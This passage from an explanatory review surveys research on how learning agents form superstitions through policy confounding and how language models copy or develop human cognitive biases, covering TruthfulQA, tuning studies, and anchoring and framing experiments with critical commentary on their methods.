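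The researchers also noticed that the run to the corner took about as long as the banker's delay, so the agent could use the distance to predict the payment. This explanation seems better because all five agents went to the far side, though not all to the same corner, and accidents would probably have scattered them more widely. The objection is much the same as the one about the pecking pigeons.

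The agents also missed real causes. Early in training, when they moved at random, they often paid all three bankers in the game and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the bankers because each payment immediately lowered their score, and only later rediscovered the green one. The other two, who took longer to pay out, would also have been worth paying.

### Habits that hide the cause

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) studied agents whose own behaviour created a misleading correlation. Agents see a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and choose between a green and a purple goal at the end. An agent gains 1 point for reaching the matching goal, and loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one and 0.1 for each step. A trained agent takes one path after green and another after purple, so it can then choose the goal based on its position and forget the signal without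 losing any points. When the researchers added ice that made agents slip from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the right goal.

Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, a policy being an agent's rule for choosing actions. It occurs when

average reward at a position the agent reached by its own policy ≠ average reward at that position if something else had put it there.

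An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always earns 1 point. An agent that ends up there by slipping might earn 1 or lose 1, depending on the signal. The confounding here comes from the learner's own habits, whereas it usually comes from something outside the learner.

Further training made the problem worse for some agents. Those that learned only from their latest behaviour first improved on the icy maze, then got worse as they settled into a fixed route. Agents that also learned from a store of 100,000 past experiences kept doing well, but those with a store of only 10,000 got worse because recent, nearly identical runs filled the store.

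*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) examined a possible solution in a corridor where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it stands at the door. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has the key there 99.9% of the time, so it may learn to ignore whether it has the key.

Suau's solution is to train agents on the advantage, which is how much better an action turns out than the average for the situation the agent perceives. If the agent tracks only its position, trying the door has an advantage of 0.006 with the key, because trying the door usually succeeds, and −0.994 without it. A rare failure therefore affects training more than a hundred times as much as a routine success. In three small test environments, agents trained on advantages coped when Suau forced them off their usual routes, while agents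 trained on the unadjusted values did not. The benefit disappeared when Suau rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard size, a common step in such training. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

### What deliberate experiments correct

Assigning the remedy by coin toss would help by making the two groups about equal in size. If 40 patients took it and 40 did not, with 30 recovering in each group, there would be 40 cases for the remedy and 40 against. Both recovery rates would stay at about 75%, since there was no confounding to remove. The Rescorla–Wagner learner would still give the remedy about 21 points of credit at its peak, so it would need more patients as well as balanced groups.

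To correct a superstition or habit, the agent has to do something it would normally avoid. If the agent with two useless buttons picked one at random on every tenth press, it would press each roughly 100 times or more in 2,000 presses, and both averages would settle near 0.5. In the icy maze, Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of the agents' actions with random ones during training, and performance no longer declined. But this failed in the corridor with the key, because random steps don't necessarily produce the situation the agent needs to see. A deliberate experiment would place the agent at the door without the key.

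In the blicket example, two well-chosen tests are enough. If the machine lights up with A and B together but with neither alone, both are needed. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, tested whether adults do better when they run such tests themselves. One group of 102 adults chose their own tests on a machine with four objects, while another group watched the first group's tests. Under the "both" rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. Planning a test seems to help little if people don't see its result.

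Samiei and colleagues also let six language models choose their own tests. The table shows how often each found both the right objects and the right rule.

| | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
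| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Every model did worse under "both", but GPT-5 did only slightly worse and still beat the average person. Samiei and colleagues stress that it fell short of the "top" humans, but they chose those people for their perfect scores. Each model faced only six different arrangements, four times each, so small differences mean little. The weaker models could run the same tests as GPT-5, so being able to experiment was not enough for them to do well.

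A learner may see causes where there are none because it chooses tests that can only agree with its current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this tendency in language models with a version of the blicket game, comparing how many of their tests are compatible with their current guess and how many are incompatible.

Even a well-chosen experiment cannot correct bad measurements. If a doctor who believes in the remedy is quicker to record treated patients as recovered, the remedy will appear to work even if a coin toss decided who received it. Existing tests of AI systems as scientists did not explicitly include measurement error, selection bias or hidden confounders, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGame*, built games that expose language-model agents to these problems.

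Experiments can also be too risky. Suau and colleagues note that an agent in a safety-critical job must stay within certain limits, which restrict how much it can explore. Suppose an agent that controls a chemical plant always flushes a pipe before starting a reaction, and nothing has ever gone wrong. Skipping the flush would test whether it matters, but if a failure would be disastrous and flushing is cheap, it makes sense to keep flushing. Even a very capable agent could keep a useless ritual for this reason, though it need not believe the ritual works.

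## Which errors do language models copy from human text?

A language model learns mostly from text in which people have already drawn their own conclusions, so it can acquire an error without ever meeting the evidence that misled somebody. Training rewards it for doing so. In pretraining, the penalty for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the writer actually wrote. Suppose a share p of the people who answer some question in writing give the same false answer, the rest give the true one, and the model assigns the false answer a probability q. The average penalty is then

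−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. If 70% of writers are wrong, a model that gives the false answer a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that leaned towards the truth and gave the false answer only 10% would have a penalty of 1.64. Training therefore pushes the model towards the popular mistake, even if the rest of the text contains everything needed to work out the right answer. At a temperature of zero, the model would be wrong every time, which is worse than the people it learned from.

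The same applies to common errors of reasoning, such as ignoring the base rate in the taxi problem.

However, the share p depends on the setting. Medical textbooks and chat forums contain different mistakes, and a good model learns the difference, so the errors it repeats depend on which kind of text its input resembles.

### Popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tested their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437, then wrote another 380 without testing them. The best model they tested, GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access answered 250 of them and was truthful on 94%.

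Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model repeated that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Larger models scored lower on truthfulness partly because small models gave more evasive or irrelevant answers, which counted as truthful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not evade the question.

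Lin and colleagues distinguish these "imitative falsehoods" from errors a model makes because it has not learned its training text well enough. For example, GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. Better prediction should reduce errors in multiplication but increase imitative falsehoods. To check that the questions were not just awkwardly worded, the researchers changed one to three words in each to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these altered questions. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores.

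This is strong evidence of copying, and some of the errors are hard to explain any other way. A model can learn that breaking a mirror brings exactly seven years of bad luck only from people who said so, because no sample of accurate records about mirrors, however skewed, would lead to that belief.

### Does TruthfulQA still measure anything?

Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. A 2025 post, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, reported that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The post also introduced a version with two answers per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models come close to the human score on that version.

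Some of the improvement is probably real. Lin and colleagues found that instructing GPT-3 to be truthful helped, and they expected further training with objectives other than imitation to help too. A more capable model may also be better at using context to identify reliable writers. But high scores on this benchmark are poor evidence of either kind of improvement, because a system can score well with no information about the questions.

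TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-answer version was meant to fix this, but Namjoo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could still pick the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, from six features of its wording and without seeing the question. The most useful feature was the number of negative words, which makes sense because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often that something does not happen.

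They also showed that a system can learn this style instead of the truth. They trained classifiers to tell true from false TruthfulQA answers using the internal activity of small language models. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new questions whose false answers were long, hedged and negative and whose true answers were short and direct. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B was right 27% of the time, and 45% when trained on a subset of 476 questions chosen to remove most of the difference in style.

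Models have probably also seen the benchmark's answers in training. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) argues that a public benchmark like this one inevitably ends up in training data, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that this one has. A model that has memorised the corrections to several hundred famous misconceptions could still repeat obscure ones. *Social Reasoning in Machines* adds that a model can avoid common myths and still invent facts.

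TruthfulQA therefore provides good evidence that language models once copied popular falsehoods, and that larger models did so more often, but little evidence of how often current models do. A better test would use misconceptions that are common in text but that nobody has collected into a public list, and would let models answer in their own words.

### Does tuning add biases or bring them out?

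A misconception is a single false claim, and it is usually clear where a model could have read it. A cognitive bias affects answers to many different questions, which makes its source harder to find. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, looked for the source by comparing models before and after tuning. They tested three biases:

- Decoy effect: people choose a product more often when the list also includes one that is clearly worse than it.
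- Certainty effect: people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing both probabilities by four should not change the preference under expected utility theory.
- Belief bias: people judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. They may accept that some diamonds are transparent because all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, although the conclusion does not follow.

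For the first two biases, the score is the share of answers that match the option favoured by the bias, minus the share that match it in a control question. If those shares are 90% and 70%, the score is 0.20. For belief bias, the score is a model's accuracy at judging arguments when prior belief favours the right answer, minus its accuracy when the arguments use invented words.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
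|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3, instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3, human feedback as well | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, untuned | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, untuned | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score in the table rose with tuning, although a few increases were not statistically significant. The results for the decoy effect were mixed.

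A bias score near zero can mean that a model was not really doing the task, so low scores in untuned models do not necessarily mean that tuning created the biases. In the decoy questions, untuned GPT-3 almost always chose the last product on the list. Among the GPT-3 models, those that judged arguments more accurately also showed more belief bias. When the researchers put a few unrelated example questions before the real one, untuned Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. In that case, the bias was apparently there before tuning, and the model only needed examples to follow the format. The other untuned models still scored low with examples, so this does not explain all the low scores.

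*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports an experiment to separate the two explanations. The experiment used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which respond differently to tuning. The usual tuning gives T5 a positive certainty score (0.17) and OLMo a negative one (−0.13).

They first measured how much of a model's bias is due to chance. Tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so they tuned each model three times on the same data with different random seeds. They then measured 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each. The bias scores varied moderately between seeds, slightly more than scores on a knowledge test. Averages over the three seeds had correlations of 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the versions that the models' developers had tuned, so a good part of the pattern of biases was the same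 in both.

Next they swapped the instruction data, tuning OLMo on the data normally used for T5 and T5 on the data normally used for OLMo. They again used three seeds, bringing the total to twelve tuned models. Similar biases should appear in models tuned on the same data if the instruction data caused them, or in models with the same pretraining if pretraining did.

To compare the two groupings, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and calculated a silhouette score. For each model, this takes the average distance a to the others in its group and the average distance b to the models in the other group, and calculates

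(b − a) / (the larger of a and b).

The average is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 if the grouping means nothing. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Their result shows that the choice of pretrained model mattered more than the choice between two sets of instruction data. But the score of 0.104 is low, meaning that models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart on average than models with the same pretraining. The comparison also doesn't isolate the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size too. And to save computing power, the researchers tuned relatively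 few of each model's parameters, which may have limited what the instruction data could do. This last problem is less serious because the versions of Llama 2 and Mistral had no such restriction.

The two studies are compatible. Almost any instruction data may teach a model to address a question and choose an answer, which makes its biases visible. The pretrained model may largely determine which biases appear.

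### Why an origin in pretraining does not prove copying

Pretraining text has a misleading statistical structure that could cause models to make errors even if no writer made any, so models' biases may not all come from biased writers.

People mostly write about things worth mentioning, so rare events can be overrepresented in text. A 2020 study by Shwartz and Choi (cited in Itzhak and colleagues, 2023) found that pretrained models give too much weight to rare actions and too little to common ones. Suppose one kind of accident is 1,000 times as common as another, but each accident of the rare kind is 10,000 times as likely to be reported. The rare kind will then appear in text ten times as often, even if every report is accurate and no reporter believes it is more common. A model that treated the reports as a fair sample of accidents would wrongly rank the rare kind as the more common one.

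People make a similar mistake because of the availability bias, and they read the same newspapers. So the model's error would come from pretraining and resemble the human one, but it would arise independently, from a cause they share. The other independent causes discussed earlier, such as limited capacity and too few examples of unusual questions, also operate during pretraining.

An experiment could test whether language models copy an error from human text or make it independently by training small models from scratch on text about a simulated world. A program would generate accidents and write collections of reports that cover either all accidents equally or mainly the rare ones. In half of the collections, simulated people would also state the mistaken opinion that the rare accidents are common. If a model overestimates rare accidents after training on selective reports without this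 opinion, it has made the error independently, but if it does so only when the text includes the opinion, it has copied the error. Researchers could also vary the share of texts that state the opinion, since a copied error should grow with that share.

Filtering real text would be closer to how developers build chatbots, but much harder. A filter that removed every passage showing base-rate neglect would also remove much of the text's discussion of base rates, and the model might then do badly simply because it had learned less about them. A fair comparison would need a second model trained on the same text with an equal number of correct passages on the same subjects removed instead.

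Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky considered a related experiment, pretraining the same model on different collections of text and then tuning every copy identically, but judged it too costly to run. The coin-flip networks described earlier became biased without any human examples, but they did not learn from language. The studies discussed here do not settle whether actual chatbots copy their biases from human text or develop them from a cause they share with humans.

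### Can papers about biases teach them?

A language model can pick up a bias from text that describes it, as well as from text that contains it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. In each of four studies, they described people's behaviour to a model and then asked it to make its own choices.

Their first study used two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which traded one for one. They told the models that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and gave three similar examples. The models then chose between a fixed amount and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. The models took the fixed amount more often when it was in the currency people liked. People's preference swayed the choice in 37.5% of runs when following it didn't lower the expected payout, and in 17% when following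 it halved the payout.

The second study replaced the examples with ones like "12 Tenits over 11 Tanas", a choice that anyone who valued the currencies equally would also make. The effect was about as large as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every run that people preferred Tenits. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this inference illogical.

The models' inference that people prefer Tenits is more reasonable than the paper suggests. The most informative example, a preference for 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, implies that people value a Tana at no more than about 1.5% above a Tenit, but it puts no limit on how much more they might value a Tenit. The instructions also said that people treat the two currencies differently. Someone with no prior view should therefore conclude that people probably prefer Tenits. The models' real mistake was to adopt the preference themselves after being told that the currencies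 were worth the same.

The third study concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The researchers measured it with a number λ, which is 1 for somebody who weighs the two equally and 2 for somebody who needs a possible gain of $2 to accept an equal chance of losing $1. They described to the models a fictitious experiment in which people were either averse to losses or drawn to gains, then offered the models coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after the first description and about 0.93 after the second. GPT-4o's averages were about 1.24 and 1.07. The supposed number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made no significant difference.

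In the last study, the models read the abstract of one of three real reviews of research on loss aversion. The review with the highest estimate put people's λ at 1.96. After reading its abstract, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.79, compared with 1.09 when it read nothing. The review with the lowest estimate, which Yechiam co-wrote, put λ at 1.07, and GPT-4o's λ after reading that abstract was 1.04. Qwen's λ rose much less, from 1.05 after the lowest estimate to 1.17 after the highest. GPT-4o also showed the effect when it read the full papers, which describe loss aversion as a bias.

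Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about biases may be self-fulfilling, because models that read about a bias start to show it. Their results are weak evidence for this. They put the papers in the models' instructions and told the models to answer using only that information, so a model that acted like the people in the paper may just have been following instructions. They did not train any model on the papers. In training data, a paper is one document among millions, and a model may learn from it to recognise and avoid the bias.

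A direct test would use an invented bias, such as a preference for prices containing the digit 4. Researchers could write realistic papers reporting that people have this bias, add them to a model's training text, and see whether the model's own choices changed. Since no one writes as if they had the bias, any effect would have to come from the descriptions.

### Is bias inevitable in language models?

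Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that harmful bias is an inevitable result of how developers now build these systems. A language model is good to the extent that it matches the probabilities of human text. To match them well, it almost certainly has to capture much of what goes on in people's heads when they write, including stereotypes and false beliefs as well as grammar and common sense.

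Resnik notes that nurses in America today work in healthcare, are likely to wear blue at work, and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first fact is part of what "nurse" means. The second just happens to be true, and there is nothing wrong with relying on it. The third is also true, but it would usually be wrong to use it to guess which guest at a party is a nurse. All three appear in text as patterns in how words occur together, so a model that learns only from such patterns has no basis for treating them differently.

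Resnik also doesn't think that later tuning solves the problem. Training on human ratings includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, because without it the model can lose what made it useful. The raters also have their own biases. Resnik cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models gave positive descriptions of African Americans when asked directly, but their responses to text written in African American English showed prejudice.

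Resnik's argument is about social bias, and only part of it applies to cognitive bias. A model that predicts people well has to capture their errors of judgment. To continue a story about a gambler, it has to predict that he will bet on red after a run of black. But it can represent the gambler's fallacy without committing it when somebody asks for the odds.

The nurse example applies less well to base-rate neglect. The objection to using a true fact about dresses is moral, so no calculation can show that using it is wrong. Base-rate neglect produces a false number that conflicts with the rules of probability, which are also in the training text. A program can check the answer, so developers can reward correct answers without relying on human raters, who may share the bias.

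Correcting the decoy effect and loss aversion is harder, because a choice between two phones, for example, has no correct answer. The error appears only when someone compares a model's answers to two versions of the question. Developers could still reward a model for giving the same answer to both, but they would have to anticipate the irrelevant changes. Resnik's concern about hidden prejudice also remains. A model might solve every textbook problem about base rates and still neglect them when sorting job applications, where nothing marks the task as a probability problem.

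So cognitive bias does not seem inevitable in the way Resnik thinks social bias is, at least where a program can check the answer. Even for social bias, Resnik's conclusion depends on stated assumptions, including that developers train a single general-purpose model on a huge and largely unselected sample of human text, and that the model has no evidence from outside text. Resnik accepts that bias might not be inevitable in systems trained on carefully selected material, or on images and other evidence about the world.

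## Do language models' biases match human ones, and do they weaken in stronger models?

To test a language model for a human bias, researchers usually ask it two versions of one question that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as an arbitrary number, or wording that presents an outcome as a loss instead of a gain. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, calculates the signed bias score as

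s = k × (m₂ − m₁)/(n − 1),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average answers to the first and second versions, n is the number of options on the answer scale, and k is 1 or −1, whichever makes movement in the human direction positive. Suppose a manager has to pick one of 11 budget levels, and mentioning a high number makes people pick higher levels. A model that averages option 5 without the number and option 7 with it scores (7 − 5)/10 = +0.2. A model that drops from option 5 to option 3 scores −0.2.

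Measuring only the size of the shift would make these two models look equally biased, although only one resembles people. The second model would look unbiased if researchers counted only humanlike answers, even though the irrelevant number moved its answer just as far. Averaging signed scores can also mislead, because a model that scores +0.3 on half the questions and −0.3 on the rest averages zero, even though the irrelevant detail affects every answer.

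Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the studies calculate bias differently. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) measures how far each of two answers lies from a reference point, then divides the difference between those distances by the larger one. If the answers lie one and two options above the reference point on an 11-option scale, the bias is 0.5 by this formula and 0.1 by Kraishan's.

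The amount of bias also depends on the conversation. Weerasekara and colleagues tested eight older models with and without an earlier message from the user. A neutral message raised the average size of the bias from 0.350 to 0.436 in Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it from 0.393 to 0.293 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Messages in which the user showed a particular bias did not make the models especially prone to that bias. Most results below come from single questions with no earlier conversation, so they may not match what users see.

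### Larger models give fewer biased answers, up to a point

Knipper et al. (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases in *The Bias is in the Details*. With psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios, made 25 versions of each and asked every question at five levels of detail, collecting over 2.8 million responses. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest models. The Qwen2.5 family shows the effect of size most clearly because its seven models differ mainly in their number of parameters (the adjustable values a network learns).

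| Parameters | Biased answers, all eight biases | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57% | 70% | 57% |
| 1.5 billion | 54% | 87% | 53% |
| 3 billion | 41% | 65% | 50% |
| 7 billion | 39% | 64% | 53% |
| 14 billion | 34% | 64% | 61% |
| 32 billion | 31% | 40% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 31% | 44% | 60% |

The largest models showed considerably less framing bias than smaller ones. Framing bias means choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example as a surgeon's death rate or success rate. The largest models showed no less representativeness bias, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype.

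These percentages show how often a model chose an answer that Knipper and colleagues had classed as biased, without subtracting how often it would do so in a neutral version of the question. In their example of interpretation bias, people laugh as you enter a room, and you have to say whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that guessed at random would appear biased 67% of the time. Larger models may score better partly because they understand the questions.

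Some of the answers classed as biased also seem correct. In the example of representativeness bias, an electrician and a therapist are described, one wearing overalls and the other dress trousers. Picking the formally dressed person as the therapist counts as biased, but clothes are evidence of occupation. If 60% of therapists and 10% of electricians dress formally, the odds that the formally dressed person is the therapist are (0.6 × 0.9) to (0.1 × 0.4), or 13.5 to 1. A better reasoner should choose the "biased" answer, which may be why larger models did no better on this measure.

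Knipper and colleagues did not test people on the same questions, so their results do not show whether the models were more or less biased than humans. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared the two in a 2025 *PNAS* paper on moral choices and found that models were more biased than people toward inaction and toward answering "no". Rewording a question can distinguish these biases. Someone who favours inaction would answer "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" and "yes" to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" A model that answers "no" to both gives opposite advice depending on how the user asks.

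### Human preferences, rational beliefs

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human-like on questions about preferences and more rational on questions about beliefs. The researchers gave 16 questions from psychology experiments to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They tested an older model and two more advanced ones of different sizes from each company. The table shows the clearest examples.

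| | Older model | Smaller advanced model | Larger advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: humanlike answers to six preference questions | 1 (Claude 2) | 3 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 4 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Gemini: correct answers to ten belief questions | 2 (Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 5 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 10 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also gave mostly rational answers about beliefs, but Meta's large model did not.

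One preference problem from Kahneman and Tversky has two versions. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

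A person can know every amount and probability and still choose this way, so the choice is not a statistical illusion. The same is true of loss aversion. Someone who refuses a coin toss that would either win them $150 or lose them $100 isn't mistaken about the odds, and seeing more tosses wouldn't show that losses should matter less to them. Their choices may conflict with expected utility theory, but data about the world contain no misleading pattern that would teach every learner the same preference. A machine that shows loss aversion therefore probably learned it from human examples or ratings, unless losses really are worse for it, as they would be for an agent that has to stop when it runs out of money.

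A forecasting task showed a different pattern for beliefs. Models saw a series of numbers in which each value tends to keep only a share, ρ, of the last value's distance from the average. The best forecast therefore moves part of the way back to the average, as with the trainee pilots' landings. If the average is 100, the latest value is 120 and ρ is 0.5, the best forecast is 110, but a forecaster who thinks ρ is 0.8 will say 116. People generally overestimate ρ, so they expect too little regression to the mean. Bini and colleagues found the same error in three models they class as small, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the larger versions came closer to the true ρ. In an investment task, by contrast, the larger models were more like people in letting the look of a stock's price chart affect how much they invested.

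Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human, and that more data and computing power help models find the correct statistical answers. Another possible explanation is that larger models remember more of what they read. Textbooks give the right answers to famous probability questions, but for questions about preferences they mostly report what people choose, so a model that remembered more would answer the first kind more correctly and the second kind more like a person. The results on forecasting and investment are some evidence against this explanation, because those tasks are newer and less famous.

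The study's models date from 2023 and 2024, and its counts are small. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku differ by one preference question. Current models may differ from these in either direction.

### Does more reasoning reduce bias?

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgment that slower deliberation can correct. If written reasoning works like deliberation, reasoning models should become less biased as they reason at greater length. Kraishan tested this on seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, using 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. For models that supported it, he capped reasoning at 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. He made 12,350 model calls in all.

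No model's bias shrank reliably with more reasoning. Reasoning models scored 0.031 higher on average than comparable models that did not reason, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.010 to 0.074, includes zero. The table gives the average signed score for each bias.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
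| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation (sticking with a failing project) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as humans. They showed the reverse of the human pattern for framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment, and the availability effect was close to zero. Kraishan suggests that tuning may have pushed the models past neutral and into the opposite biases.

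Testing each bias with only five scenarios is a serious weakness. Even if an irrelevant detail had no consistent effect, all five scenarios would have a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of shifting answers in the same direction, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Thousands of model calls do not solve this problem, because they repeat the same scenarios. Only anchoring and framing were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

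The large negative score for loss aversion may not reflect a bias. Kraishan notes that someone who maximised the average payout would also get a large negative score on these questions. The two versions of a question are supposed to differ only in something irrelevant, so a person who ignored that difference would score zero. If a good decision-maker scores well below zero, the difference was relevant.

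The models also did much less reasoning than the limits allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens with a limit of 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more than 1,000 at every setting and often ignored the limit. So the study found no benefit from a few hundred to a few thousand tokens of reasoning on judgments of this kind, but it could not test the effect of much longer reasoning.

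Knipper and colleagues had more encouraging results. Two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen, gave biased answers 20% and 22% of the time, compared with 31% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The improvement was largest for framing. Both findings can be true, because a model whose answers move in the opposite direction to people's would look resistant to framing in a count of humanlike answers, but sensitive to it on a scale that also records the direction of the shift.

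### Anchoring and knowledge

Findings conflict on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites three studies. In 2025, Huang and others found less anchoring in reasoning models on factual questions, and Takenami and others found less in price negotiations. But Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor.

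A model's confidence in its answer may explain some of the disagreement. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Owusu and Feldman in which models with low confidence followed anchors even when their answers were accurate, while models that were confidently wrong could resist them. A model that can recall a mountain's height doesn't need to estimate it from a number in the prompt. Kraishan's management scenarios have no answer to look up, so the anchor can have more influence.

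Jhang tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with anchors 1.5 times too high and 1.5 times too low. The anchoring index was

ln(estimate after high anchor/estimate after low anchor)/ln(high anchor/low anchor).

The index is 0 if the anchors don't affect a model's estimates and 1 if the estimates move in full proportion to the anchors. If the true answer is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67, and estimates of 110 and 95 would give an index of about 0.18.

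When the prompt said the anchor came from a random-number generator, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average anchoring indices, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged about 0.95. But Jhang had to drop the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because they already knew too many of the answers. Their resistance to anchoring on such questions may come from knowledge rather than better judgment, and it might disappear on a forecast or valuation where nobody could know the answer in advance.

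Jhang also presented the same numbers as coming from a reliable source. Moving toward the number is often sensible in that case, whereas a random number should have no effect. By the shrinkage formula, the less sure an estimator is of its own answer, the more weight it should give a reliable source.

### Why passing a famous puzzle proves little

Most classic tests of bias appear many times in language models' training text, usually with the answer. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by giving both the original puzzles and edited versions to Jev, a model from autumn 2026 that returns a choice and a probability for each option without writing any text.

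Jev answered the original version of the conjunction problem correctly in all 500 responses, but answered an edited version incorrectly in all 500. In the edited version, it chose "has this occupation and belongs to an activist group" as more probable than "has this occupation", with an average confidence of about 95%. The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios, and Jev was wrong in 54% of its responses to them. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine, so a test with only one scenario could have found an error rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

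Framing had opposite effects in the two versions of the puzzle. In the original, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev gave to the risky option by about 34 percentage points, as it would in people. In the edited version, it lowered that probability by about 11 points. Jev's choices hardly changed, so looking only at them would suggest that framing had almost no effect. When the outcomes were described as losses, Jev took the safe option in 97% of its answers, compared with 22% of people in the original experiment.

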